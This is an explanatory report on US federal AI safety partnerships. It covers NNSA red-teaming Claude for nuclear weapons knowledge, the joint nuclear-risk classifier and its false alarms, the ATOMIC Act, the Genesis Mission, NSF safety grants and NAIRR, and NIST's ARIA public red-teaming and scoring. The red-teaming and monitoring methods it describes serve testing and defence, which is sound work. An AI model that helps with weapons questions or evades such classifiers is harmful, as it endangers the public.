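NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. Anthropic disclosed the work to Axios that November (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). NNSA's experts attacked the model to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

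Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. Wendin Smith, then NNSA's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government took part because there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could generate answers that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

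Neither side published the findings, so the public does not know whether Claude revealed anything dangerous or how its two versions compared. Anthropic said it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most of CAISI's tests, because a list of the weapons questions that Claude answered correctly would help a bomb maker.

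### Building a detector without exchanging secrets

After a year of these attacks, the partners began building a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

Each partner had information it could not give the other. NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

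1. NNSA drew on its attacks on Claude to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
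4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

An indicator can be useful without revealing the secret behind it. A company that makes safes could tell a bank's guards to watch for anyone asking about a particular hinge without explaining how a thief could exploit it, but the guards would still learn that the hinge matters. NNSA's list probably reveals a little in the same way, which would be a good reason not to publish it.

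In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. A company spokesperson said the test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of the whole set. A set of 300 would contain about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

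Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time. And a rate of 1% could be a nuisance in practice. Suppose Claude has 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, and 10 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read roughly 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. (The traffic figures are invented.)

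The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier would work in practice. Anthropic wrote the test prompts from NNSA's examples and built the classifier from NNSA's indicators, so both reflected the same ideas about what a dangerous conversation looks like. A real bomb maker might phrase questions differently or spread them over several weeks. Anthropic does not say whether it measured the rate on prompts it had not already used to improve the classifier.

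### How the classifier did on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment, and it soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic corrected this with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together and summarises them. The extra context showed that these users were following the news.

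The classifier also flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own staff, who were routinely attacking the company's systems with deliberately worrying prompts. They did not know the classifier was running, so they had not written their prompts with it in mind, which made this a fairer test than the artificial prompts. But these were employees imitating criminals, and Anthropic mentions no real attempt to develop a weapon in its account. The company calls the classifier's performance effective but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for real traffic.

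Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. Another company using the classifier would probably also need staff to review flagged conversations and, ideally, its own arrangement with NNSA to keep the indicators up to date.

### Was there anything to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to catch.

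This objection is strong against the worry that Claude will recite a secret document, but weaker against the worry that it will work out dangerous information on its own. Phillips and Morland had no secret documents either, and the government still considered what they produced dangerous. Models have also become much better at physics since 2024. NNSA could settle much of the argument by saying whether Claude ever produced Restricted Data in the tests, but that answer may be secret.

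It is also unclear how much a weapon design matters, since a bomb maker with a perfect design still needs fissile material. Phillips said his design showed that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because a student could do the design work. Zhang and Henderson likewise suggest that if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for anyone, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps than on the information.

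Outsiders cannot check the indicators, prompts or labels. NNSA checked the labels, which is better than a company checking its own, but NNSA was also a partner in the project. A cleared expert from a third organisation could write new prompts without seeing the classifier, test it on them and publish only the score. That would reveal very little about weapons and resolve most doubts about the test.

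### A quarrel with a different department

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The order applied to the Energy Department too, although the dispute did not concern its nuclear risk testing. Claude was available across the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

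An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). By 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log back in to Claude (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). The court later ruled in Anthropic's favour, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. It is unclear whether the nuclear work stopped during the dispute or continued after it.

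CAISI could lose access to a model if its developer stops sharing it. Here the government itself put the partnership at risk, in a dispute over the terms on which it bought the same company's product. An agency could reduce this risk by working with several developers. OpenAI made a separate agreement with the national laboratories in January 2025, mainly to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models. The agreement also covered work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. This advice concerns how the laboratories use AI and does not involve testing OpenAI's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

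Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would set up a seven-year programme at the Energy Department to test AI models for nuclear risks. Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access to their models and the technical information needed to test them, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The testers would look for sensitive nuclear information, ways around safeguards, deceptive behaviour and unpredictable actions in high-stakes settings.

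The bill goes further than H.R. 9363, which would leave CAISI's tests voluntary. It would also require the department to report to Congress within a year and annually after that, whereas Biden had asked for reports only to the president. A university or small company with a very capable model would fall below the $2 billion threshold.

### The Genesis Mission's rules for partners

The Energy Department's largest AI partnership, the Genesis Mission, is instead meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025. The department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, where researchers can train models and use AI agents to run experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

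Trump's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), gives much more detailed instructions about partners than NSM-25 did. Section 5(c) directs the energy secretary to set up ways of working with outside organizations that have advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise. These may include CRADAs and agreements that let outsiders use a laboratory's equipment. The secretary must also take four steps to make such partnerships easier.

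The department must develop standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing. Private contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories, so a company working with three laboratories might otherwise have to negotiate three different contracts.

The department must set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results, and on protecting trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments that an AI system directs. Suppose a company's model, trained on federal data, proposes a new battery material, and a robot at a national laboratory makes it. Under American patent law only humans can be inventors, so the company, the laboratory and the scientist who set up the experiment could all have a claim, or nobody might be able to patent the material. The order leaves the department to decide how to handle such cases. The public-domain rule of NIST's consortium would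 be unlikely to attract a battery company.

Outside partners must meet "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity, and comply with secrecy, privacy and export laws.

**Vetting.** The department must also check and authorise every user and collaborator who wants access to the mission's resources.

The order gives the secretary no deadline for any of this, although it sets dates for the platform, including 270 days to seek to demonstrate a first working version. As with NSM-25, the work depends on existing law and the money Congress provides. The secretary must report to the president every year on what the partnerships have achieved and whether the department needs new legal powers. The first report was due on 24 November 2026.

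Safety researchers could use most of these rules as they stand. For example, a standard model-sharing agreement would save time for a laboratory that wanted to look for hidden behaviour in a company's model. The strict vetting might be a problem, since some of the best people for this work are foreign graduate students or belong to small nonprofits with no experience of federal security rules.

### Who joined, and how much of the work concerns safety

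In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, according to the trade magazine American Infrastructure, which also lists OpenAI as a participant. By July 2026 the mission had a consortium of all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. The department was only then starting to add universities.

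The partners had by then promised more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). This figure is not really comparable with CAISI's $10 million for the year, because it includes computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and research partnerships as well as cash. The department did not say how much of each was promised. A cloud company that promises $50 million of computing time at its list price gives up much less than that, particularly if its machines would otherwise be idle.

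AI safety is a minor part of the Genesis Mission. Trump's order does not mention AI safety research, and the six priority fields it names are manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The subjects NVIDIA lists for its memorandum with the department include robotics, fusion and supply chains, but not AI safety. Anthropic mentions the nuclear classifier as a past project in its announcement of a Genesis partnership.

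The closest thing to an exception is the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore introduced in April 2026. Electric utilities and other users upload a model that helps run the power grid, then attack the model. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, leak sensitive data or perform worse when something fails, according to Edwards (2026) in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that every model faces comparable attacks, so a utility can see which is the most robust and by how much.

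Most of this is AI security in NSM-25's sense, since it concerns attacks on the system. But a grid model that cuts power to a hospital after an attack has also failed on safety, and the people who choose such models can use the results. The testbed would not detect an operator's habit of trusting the model too much, because it examines the model apart from the control room.

NIST joined the mission on 4 August 2026, through a memorandum with the department's Office of Science. The two will cooperate in biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST is contributing two projects it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. One uses AI to make drones and aims to increase production capacity tenfold in two years. The other builds AI agents to detect cyberattacks on power grids, water systems, banks and hospitals and repair the damage. NIST's announcement does not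 mention CAISI or the testing of frontier models, even though NIST has more experience testing them than most of the mission's other members.

The mission may still give nuclear testers better equipment. NNSA has authorised its first cloud system for secret information and Restricted Data, which it developed with Amazon Web Services and will use for Genesis work, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Testers need a company's model and the government's secrets on the same computers. A system like this could hold both, but NNSA would need developers to supply their models. Its head, Brandon Williams, said that industry now spends so much more on AI that the government can no longer "set the terms".

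## The National Science Foundation: research paid for with foundations and companies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays researchers, mostly at universities, to study questions they propose themselves, and they usually publish what they find. Its partners contribute money or equipment rather than models to examine, because NSF does not test frontier models as the AI center and the Energy Department do. In 2023 two philanthropic funders joined NSF in a grant programme for AI safety. Since 2024 companies have donated computing power and other help to academics through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR).

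### Donations with almost no strings

Section 1870 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *General authority of Foundation*, allows NSF to keep cash donations. The donor may require only that NSF use the money for "one or more of the general purposes of the Foundation", except that a donor may pay for a specific prize competition in basic research.

This is nearly the opposite of the Commerce Department's rule, which is to follow a donor's terms as closely as it can. Read literally, section 1870 would not let a foundation give NSF $5 million on condition that it all be spent on interpretability, but foundations do pay for particular NSF programmes.

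This is probably because the two sides agree on the subject before any money moves. Under the procedure NSF now describes to prospective partners, NSF and the partner first find a topic they both care about and sign a memorandum of intent. NSF's template for that document covers only broad areas of cooperation and leaves specific projects to a later "partnership management plan". The plan sets out each side's role, the timetable, what they will share, and how closely the partner will deal with applicants and grant winners. A donor that has helped to design a programme has less need to attach conditions to its donation. But if NSF later changed the programme, the donor might have little legal basis for asking for its money back.

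Some foundations want more control than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* describes a September 2025 meeting between NSF and 27 philanthropic organisations, where participants discussed sending money through an intermediary when a foundation's rules conflict with the government's. The foundation can then keep its own reporting requirements while supporting work that fits NSF's plans.

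Section 1870 also lets NSF accept equipment and unpaid help. The fiscal 2026 budget tables NSF sent to Congress put cash donations at a flat $40 million a year, less than half of one percent of its roughly $9 billion budget.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for research on making AI systems safe, in a call titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES). Its partners were Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to donors, and Good Ventures, a foundation that has supplied much of the money for those grants. The three planned to spend $20 million over two years. As part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, so taxpayers probably paid for most of it.

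A "learning-enabled" system has a part that learned from data, such as a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. Engineers usually judge such a part by its average score on a fixed set of test cases. They can infer little from that score about rare conditions missing from the test set, and those may be the conditions in which the car kills someone. NSF wanted methods that would still work in such conditions, or at least warn an operator that the system could not handle them. Its examples of bad behaviour included unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and "competently achieving unintended objectives", a longstanding worry in AI safety.

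Applicants had to define safety for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it. Larger projects also had to include experiments on a real system. NSF excluded proposals that ignored safety, improved it mainly by raising a system's ordinary accuracy, or were about defending a system against attackers.

The exclusion of accuracy work was meant to keep grants from going to research that companies already have good reason to fund. Better image recognition, for example, makes a car safer, but car makers already have a strong incentive to pay for it. Readers of the announcement post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research* disagreed about how much the rule excluded. One pointed out that it would still permit research from which people learned more about making models capable than about making them safe, as long as the safety benefit did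 not come only from better scores on standard tasks.

The funders influenced the subject of the programme much more than the choice of winners. NSF described the call as building on "joint goals" with the two funders, and according to the post, a year of negotiation preceded it. NSF then ran its normal peer review, in which a programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts and makes a recommendation to a more senior official. The funders could observe the process and read the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, but had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

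### Robots, power grids and a little generative AI

NSF had expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. In the first round, it gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million.

Most of the projects dealt with machines that move or control something:

- **Princeton University** would build a supervisor that watches what a robot or self-driving car is doing and steps in when necessary.
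- **The University of Virginia** would put driving software through rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and then improve the software so that it does not fail in the same way again.
- **Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley** would stress-test AI used in power systems against unusual events.
- **The University of Wisconsin-Madison** would design algorithms that detect when incoming data differ from anything the system has seen.

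Only two of the 11 dealt mainly with AI that generates text or other sequences. Harvard researchers would look for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT stay within their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois would check and enforce limits on what a model generates.

One of the two University of Pennsylvania projects had "conformal" in its title, which refers to a statistical technique that can provide one kind of safety guarantee. Suppose a home robot judges distances with a camera, and researchers record 99 of its errors. If the 95th smallest error is 30 centimetres, a robot that always allows for an error of that size will have a big enough margin at least 95% of the time. This holds however the neural network that processes the camera's images works, so nobody has to understand the network. But the new cases must resemble the 99 old ones.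 If the researchers made their measurements in daylight and the owner uses the robot in the dark, the guarantee no longer applies.

Several of the projects tackled this weakness in different ways, but researchers were still struggling with it in February 2025, when SLES grant winners met other safety researchers at a University of Pennsylvania workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes what their methods could not yet do. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Mathematical verification does, but it is hard to apply to large systems and to properties that nobody can write as a formula, such as "looks like a pedestrian". Monitoring a system in use is hard because the monitor often has no right answer to check against. Much computer vision research also defends against tiny artificial changes to an image rather than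 the rain and fog that cars meet in practice.

The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. They sorted the proposed definitions into three groups: keeping the system out of bad states, resisting attackers, and behaving in a way that people can understand and predict. Under the third, a model that gives a correct answer for a bad reason is unsafe. They agreed that the setting matters a great deal, since a robot spilling water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could do real harm in the home of someone who needs assistance.

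This research agenda came less than two years after the first deadline for proposals. NSF had said the programme would count as a success if developers could explain in plain language why a system was safe to use in unpredictable surroundings, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. The workshop report describes the main questions as unsolved and in need of long-term research, so the field was still far from meeting that standard.

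The report may help the case for partnerships most by explaining why government should pay for safety research at all. Participants argued that safety is hard to turn into revenue, so industry gives it a lower priority, which makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. This argument is strongest for methods that any company could copy, and weaker for faults that embarrass a company or lose it customers, because developers have their own reasons to fix those.

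NSF made a second round of awards in 2024 and has since archived the programme. The original call covered only two years, so the programme lapsed without NSF having to cancel it. The larger grants can last four years, so some of the research could continue into 2028. NSF is also planning an interpretability programme with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

### Computing power for academics

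The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) addresses a shortage of computing power. A university team may have a good idea for a safety experiment but be unable to run it, because training or closely examining a large model takes expensive chips. NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 13 federal partners, according to its *NAIRR at 2 years*. Companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft also joined.

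A NAIRR award normally provides access to resources, not cash. A researcher or teacher applies for what a project needs, such as time on a supercomputer, cloud credits, a dataset or the use of a model. The pilot then matches successful applicants with a provider, which keeps ownership of any machines. In a typical gift, the cloud company Voltage Park, a later partner, offered high-performance computing and help from its experts, according to NSF's announcement.

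By September 2026 the pilot had more than 25 private partners and had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's larger count, about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, includes people who used the resources for teaching (Bruch, 2026, in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

Neither figure shows how much the pilot has done for AI safety. One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", but the others are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and wider use of public and private resources. A project that uses donated chips to predict protein shapes counts the same as one that looks for hidden behaviour in a language model. NSF's September announcement does not break down the 800 projects by subject, so it does not show what share concerned safety.

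### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF kept it going and is making it a lasting part of its research infrastructure. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre, which the San Diego centre will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The operations centre will run a single website for NAIRR, train and support users, and coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply it. The award pays mainly for organisation, so NAIRR will still depend on those suppliers for most of its computing power.

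NSF is using a similar division of labour in its new regional AI infrastructure hubs, a $100 million programme for up to ten groups of universities, companies, charities and state and local governments. NSF will pay for coordination and training, while the partners pool their contributions to build and run the computers.

Congress has not yet given NAIRR a statute of its own. Earlier in 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NSF can run NAIRR under its general powers, but a statute would make the programme harder to close, as with CAISI.

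NSF has also adopted the term "super intelligence" from the order of September 2026. Its web page *Super Intelligence* uses the term for the whole field, including NSF's own research since the early 1960s, but still lists the "National AI Research Resource Pilot" under its old name.

### How small the sums are

NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI research and related work. SLES, at about $10 million a year, was roughly 1.4% of that.

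Private spending is much larger. A developer that just met the ATOMIC Act's threshold of $2 billion over five years would spend as much as SLES's annual budget in about nine days, and the largest developers spend far more. The $800 million in support that partners had promised the Genesis Mission by July 2026 was about 40 times what NSF and its partners planned to spend on SLES.

Ellen Zegura, then the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, accepted in January 2026 that NSF "will be priced out" of the most powerful computing. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she said NSF aimed to give many researchers access to the next level down, close enough to the top that a promising idea could move up. This is sensible for much safety research, because a team can develop a way of detecting hidden rules on a small model and leave a company to try it on a large one. But some dangerous behaviour may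 appear only in the most capable models, and academics with second-tier computers could not study how it arises during training.

Compared with other funding for AI safety, SLES looks much bigger. A reader of the announcement post cited an estimate that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on the subject in 2020. Later programmes are of a similar size:

| Programme | Main backers | Money | Projects |
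|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, first round | NSF and two philanthropic funders | $10.9 million | 11 |
| AI Safety Science | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy | $10 million | 27 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 group | Fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum | Over $5 million | 11 |
| Alignment Project | UK government, other governments, companies and charities | £27 million in total | 60 in the first group |

The figures for the other three come from Adams's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* and UK AISI. Like SLES, the British programme pools public and private money, but it also takes money or other support from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services and focuses on keeping AI systems under human control.

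### Does outside money make the research faster?

Negotiating SLES took a year. Applicants then had three months to write proposals, and NSF aims to decide within six months of a deadline. On that timetable, the first grants came about 21 months after the first talks. NSF now says that partners can usually sign a memorandum of intent in less than a month, but foundations at the 2025 meeting said such agreements take months. Adding money to an existing programme should be faster than setting up a new one, because NSF has already written the rules and found the reviewers.

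Some people in the field doubted that it needed more money. The forum comment *How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make* argued that private safety funders already had plenty of money, expert advisers and quick application forms, but struggled to find enough good applicants. On this view, NSF would add a slower process and probably fund weaker projects.

Most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods and the study of computer-controlled machines, according to the workshop report. Many of them might never have applied to a small funder concerned with advanced AI. If researchers were scarce, drawing in established professors and their students was worth more than one would guess from the dollar figure. It is uncertain how much of their work on robots and power grids will carry over to language models.

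In 2019, Amazon and NSF each put about $10 million into research on fairness in AI, prompting a dispute over whether donors would steer the work. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, wrote in *Nature* that such research needed public funding and that companies should not fill the gap, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). A researcher named Weber told VentureBeat that Amazon was benefiting from the prestige of NSF's peer review and should "just give money" to the agency (*Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*).

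NSF replied that Amazon had no part in choosing proposals, that the results would be open, and that Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grant winner agreed. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* found no reason to think that NSF had lost its independence. These safeguards deal well with favouritism between applicants but do much less about the choice of subject, which happens before anyone applies. A company could support excellent, independent research on biased algorithms without ever funding research on whether its product should exist.

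SLES suggests that a donor's influence over research topics is also limited. Open Philanthropy contributed because it was worried about advanced AI, but most of the first-round money went to projects on robots, vehicles and other machines. Peer reviewers and applicants' interests seem to have shaped the programme at least as much as the donors did.

**Gifts can tie researchers to a supplier.** In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024), Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objects that NAIRR depends on partnerships that could be lucrative for large technology companies. A team that spends a year writing software for one company's cloud may become a paying customer when the free credits run out, and its students will take the habit of using that cloud to their next jobs. FedScoop reported that the institute and another research group, Data & Society, wanted NSF to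 spend instead on scholarships, neglected subjects and fellowships in government agencies.

If a company donates access to a model only through an online service, safety researchers can query the model but cannot inspect its inner workings. They may also need the company's permission to attack it, like the waiver that CAISI negotiated for its testers. The company could refuse, or could decline to renew the donation after a paper that embarrasses it.

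The best reply is that many academics would otherwise have no comparable computing power, and that NAIRR's many partners give them some choice. Public supercomputers and models that anyone can download further reduce their dependence on donors. NSF could reduce it more by requiring donors to let researchers publish without approval and to give notice before withdrawing access.

Donors also have reason to worry about NSF. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's discretionary budget by 56.9% for fiscal 2026, from $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress refused and kept funding near its previous level, according to a George Mason University budget summary. The administration proposed deep cuts again for fiscal 2027 (APS News (2026)). NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025 and has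 terminated grants it had already awarded.

Even cuts that Congress rejects can discourage partners. Foundation leaders at the 2025 meeting said their boards hesitate to join programmes when nobody can guarantee the federal share from one budget to the next. A foundation that pays a quarter of the cost of a four-year programme may be left with an unfinished project if the federal money is cut. It can avoid that risk by funding researchers directly, as Schmidt Sciences did, but it then has to find its own reviewers.

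## Socio-technical research at NIST and the National Science Foundation

Most of the partnerships described so far study AI systems in isolation. Biden also wanted faster progress in socio-technical research, which requires studying the people who use a system or live with its effects. When he signed NSM-25, NIST and NSF already had three projects of this kind: ARIA, a NIST method for testing AI with members of the public; TRAILS, a university institute; and ReDDDoT, a grant programme.

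### ARIA's three kinds of test

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to find out how AI applications behave when people use them. Measuring impacts takes "more than how well a model functions in a laboratory setting", Reva Schwartz, who then led the programme, said in NIST's launch statement. Each application goes through three kinds of test:

- **Model testing.** An engineer sends it a fixed list of prompts to check that it works as its developer intended.
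- **Red-teaming.** People try to make it break its rules.
- **Field testing.** People use it for an ordinary purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for a pilot in autumn 2024. NIST set three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning a trip without inventing facts.

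NIST deliberately chose harmless tasks to represent real risks. NIST (2025) told the red-teamers that a plot spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information, and a forbidden ingredient for problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias. A false travel tip, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu, stood in for any falsehood that a model states confidently. Members of the public could therefore attack the applications without seeing anything dangerous. But the results may not carry over to the real risks, because a developer may train a model extensively to protect passwords and very little to withhold plot spoilers.

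Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, recruited the red-teamers. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) explains that companies' own red teams are often not diverse enough and tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users'. The pilot addressed only part of this problem, because the public could find new ways to break the rules but NIST had already decided which rules to test.

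### From conversations to a score

NIST combines the results into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe it as a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and one number at the top:

1. Testers answer questionnaires, and expert annotators judge the conversations. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk.
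2. It averages the answers to each question over many conversations, then averages the questions, keeping testers and annotators separate. For field tests it uses the median.
3. It averages the testers' and annotators' results to get a score for each kind of test.
4. It takes the highest of these scores as the overall score.

In the red-teaming of the travel planner, for example, annotators gave 3.52 and testers 2.24, which average 2.88. NIST published scores for three applications:

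| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good result on one test cannot offset a bad result on another. But the outcome can then depend on the smallest sample. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists only eight prompts. An average of its three scores would be about 4.2.

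### Where people and scripts disagreed

The television guide did fairly well on scripted prompts but worse with people, which scripted tests alone would not have shown. The typical field tester rated its helpfulness and completeness at the midpoint of the scale, and their satisfaction with it no higher.

The field testers also disagreed with the experts. The typical tester strongly denied that the guide had revealed spoilers, but annotators who read the same conversations found that it had broken rules. Both could be right, because annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation. A tester who had never seen the series might also fail to recognise a spoiler.

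The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. It scored badly on the scripts, but its users were mostly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The pilot did not establish which explanation is right. A developer would need to know, because the product is dangerous if users are missing allergens, whereas unrealistic prompts would mean that NIST needs a better test.

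These disagreements are good evidence for testing AI with people, but the scores are weak evidence about the three applications because they come from 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated conversations. NIST had planned field tests with "hundreds or even thousands" of participants, according to a summary by the consultancy ML Strategies. If a fault affects one user in 20, a group of 19 testers has about a 38% chance of missing it, even if they all use the same application.

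NIST warned against using the scores to rank models because it had no method for calculating their uncertainty. The applications also did different tasks. Even the experts struggled with some judgements. Across the pilot, when NIST asked annotators whether an application had broken a rule, they initially said yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times.

The pilot did not measure what happened to people afterwards. Field testers said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but a questionnaire completed on the spot cannot show whether anyone fell ill or missed a train. NIST's original overview, *AI Evaluations*, described plans to develop measures of societal impact and share the pilot's data with outside researchers so they could help. The published scores instead cover validity and reliability, meaning whether an application does its job and does it consistently.

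Politics probably does not explain all of this narrowing. A month before Trump took office, NIST finished *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), in which it was already building its score around "contextual robustness", or how well a system keeps working in varied real conditions.

### TRAILS and public participation

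The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. The University of Maryland leads the institute, and the other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. It brings computer scientists together with social scientists, lawyers, educators and policy experts, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023).

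TRAILS studies participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to decide what it should do. Suppose a city housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. Engineers might aim for the most correct answers. Tenants might say that a wrong eviction deadline is far worse than no answer, and ask for a chatbot that sends them to a clerk when it is unsure. An accuracy test cannot settle that choice, because it depends on what a mistake costs the tenant. (The example is invented.)

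The institute funds small projects through seed grants and announced seven in its third round on 22 July 2025 (TRAILS, 2025). Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* apparently describes the same round, which would make the average grant about $107,000. That is enough to run a pilot study, but probably not to follow a large group of users for several years.

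One of the institute's aims is to increase trust in AI, but increased trust is a risky measure of success. A tired nurse who accepts every ranking on her screen trusts the model completely, and her patients would be safer if she trusted it less. Participation improves safety only if people come to trust each system as much as its reliability warrants.

### ReDDDoT's 44 awards

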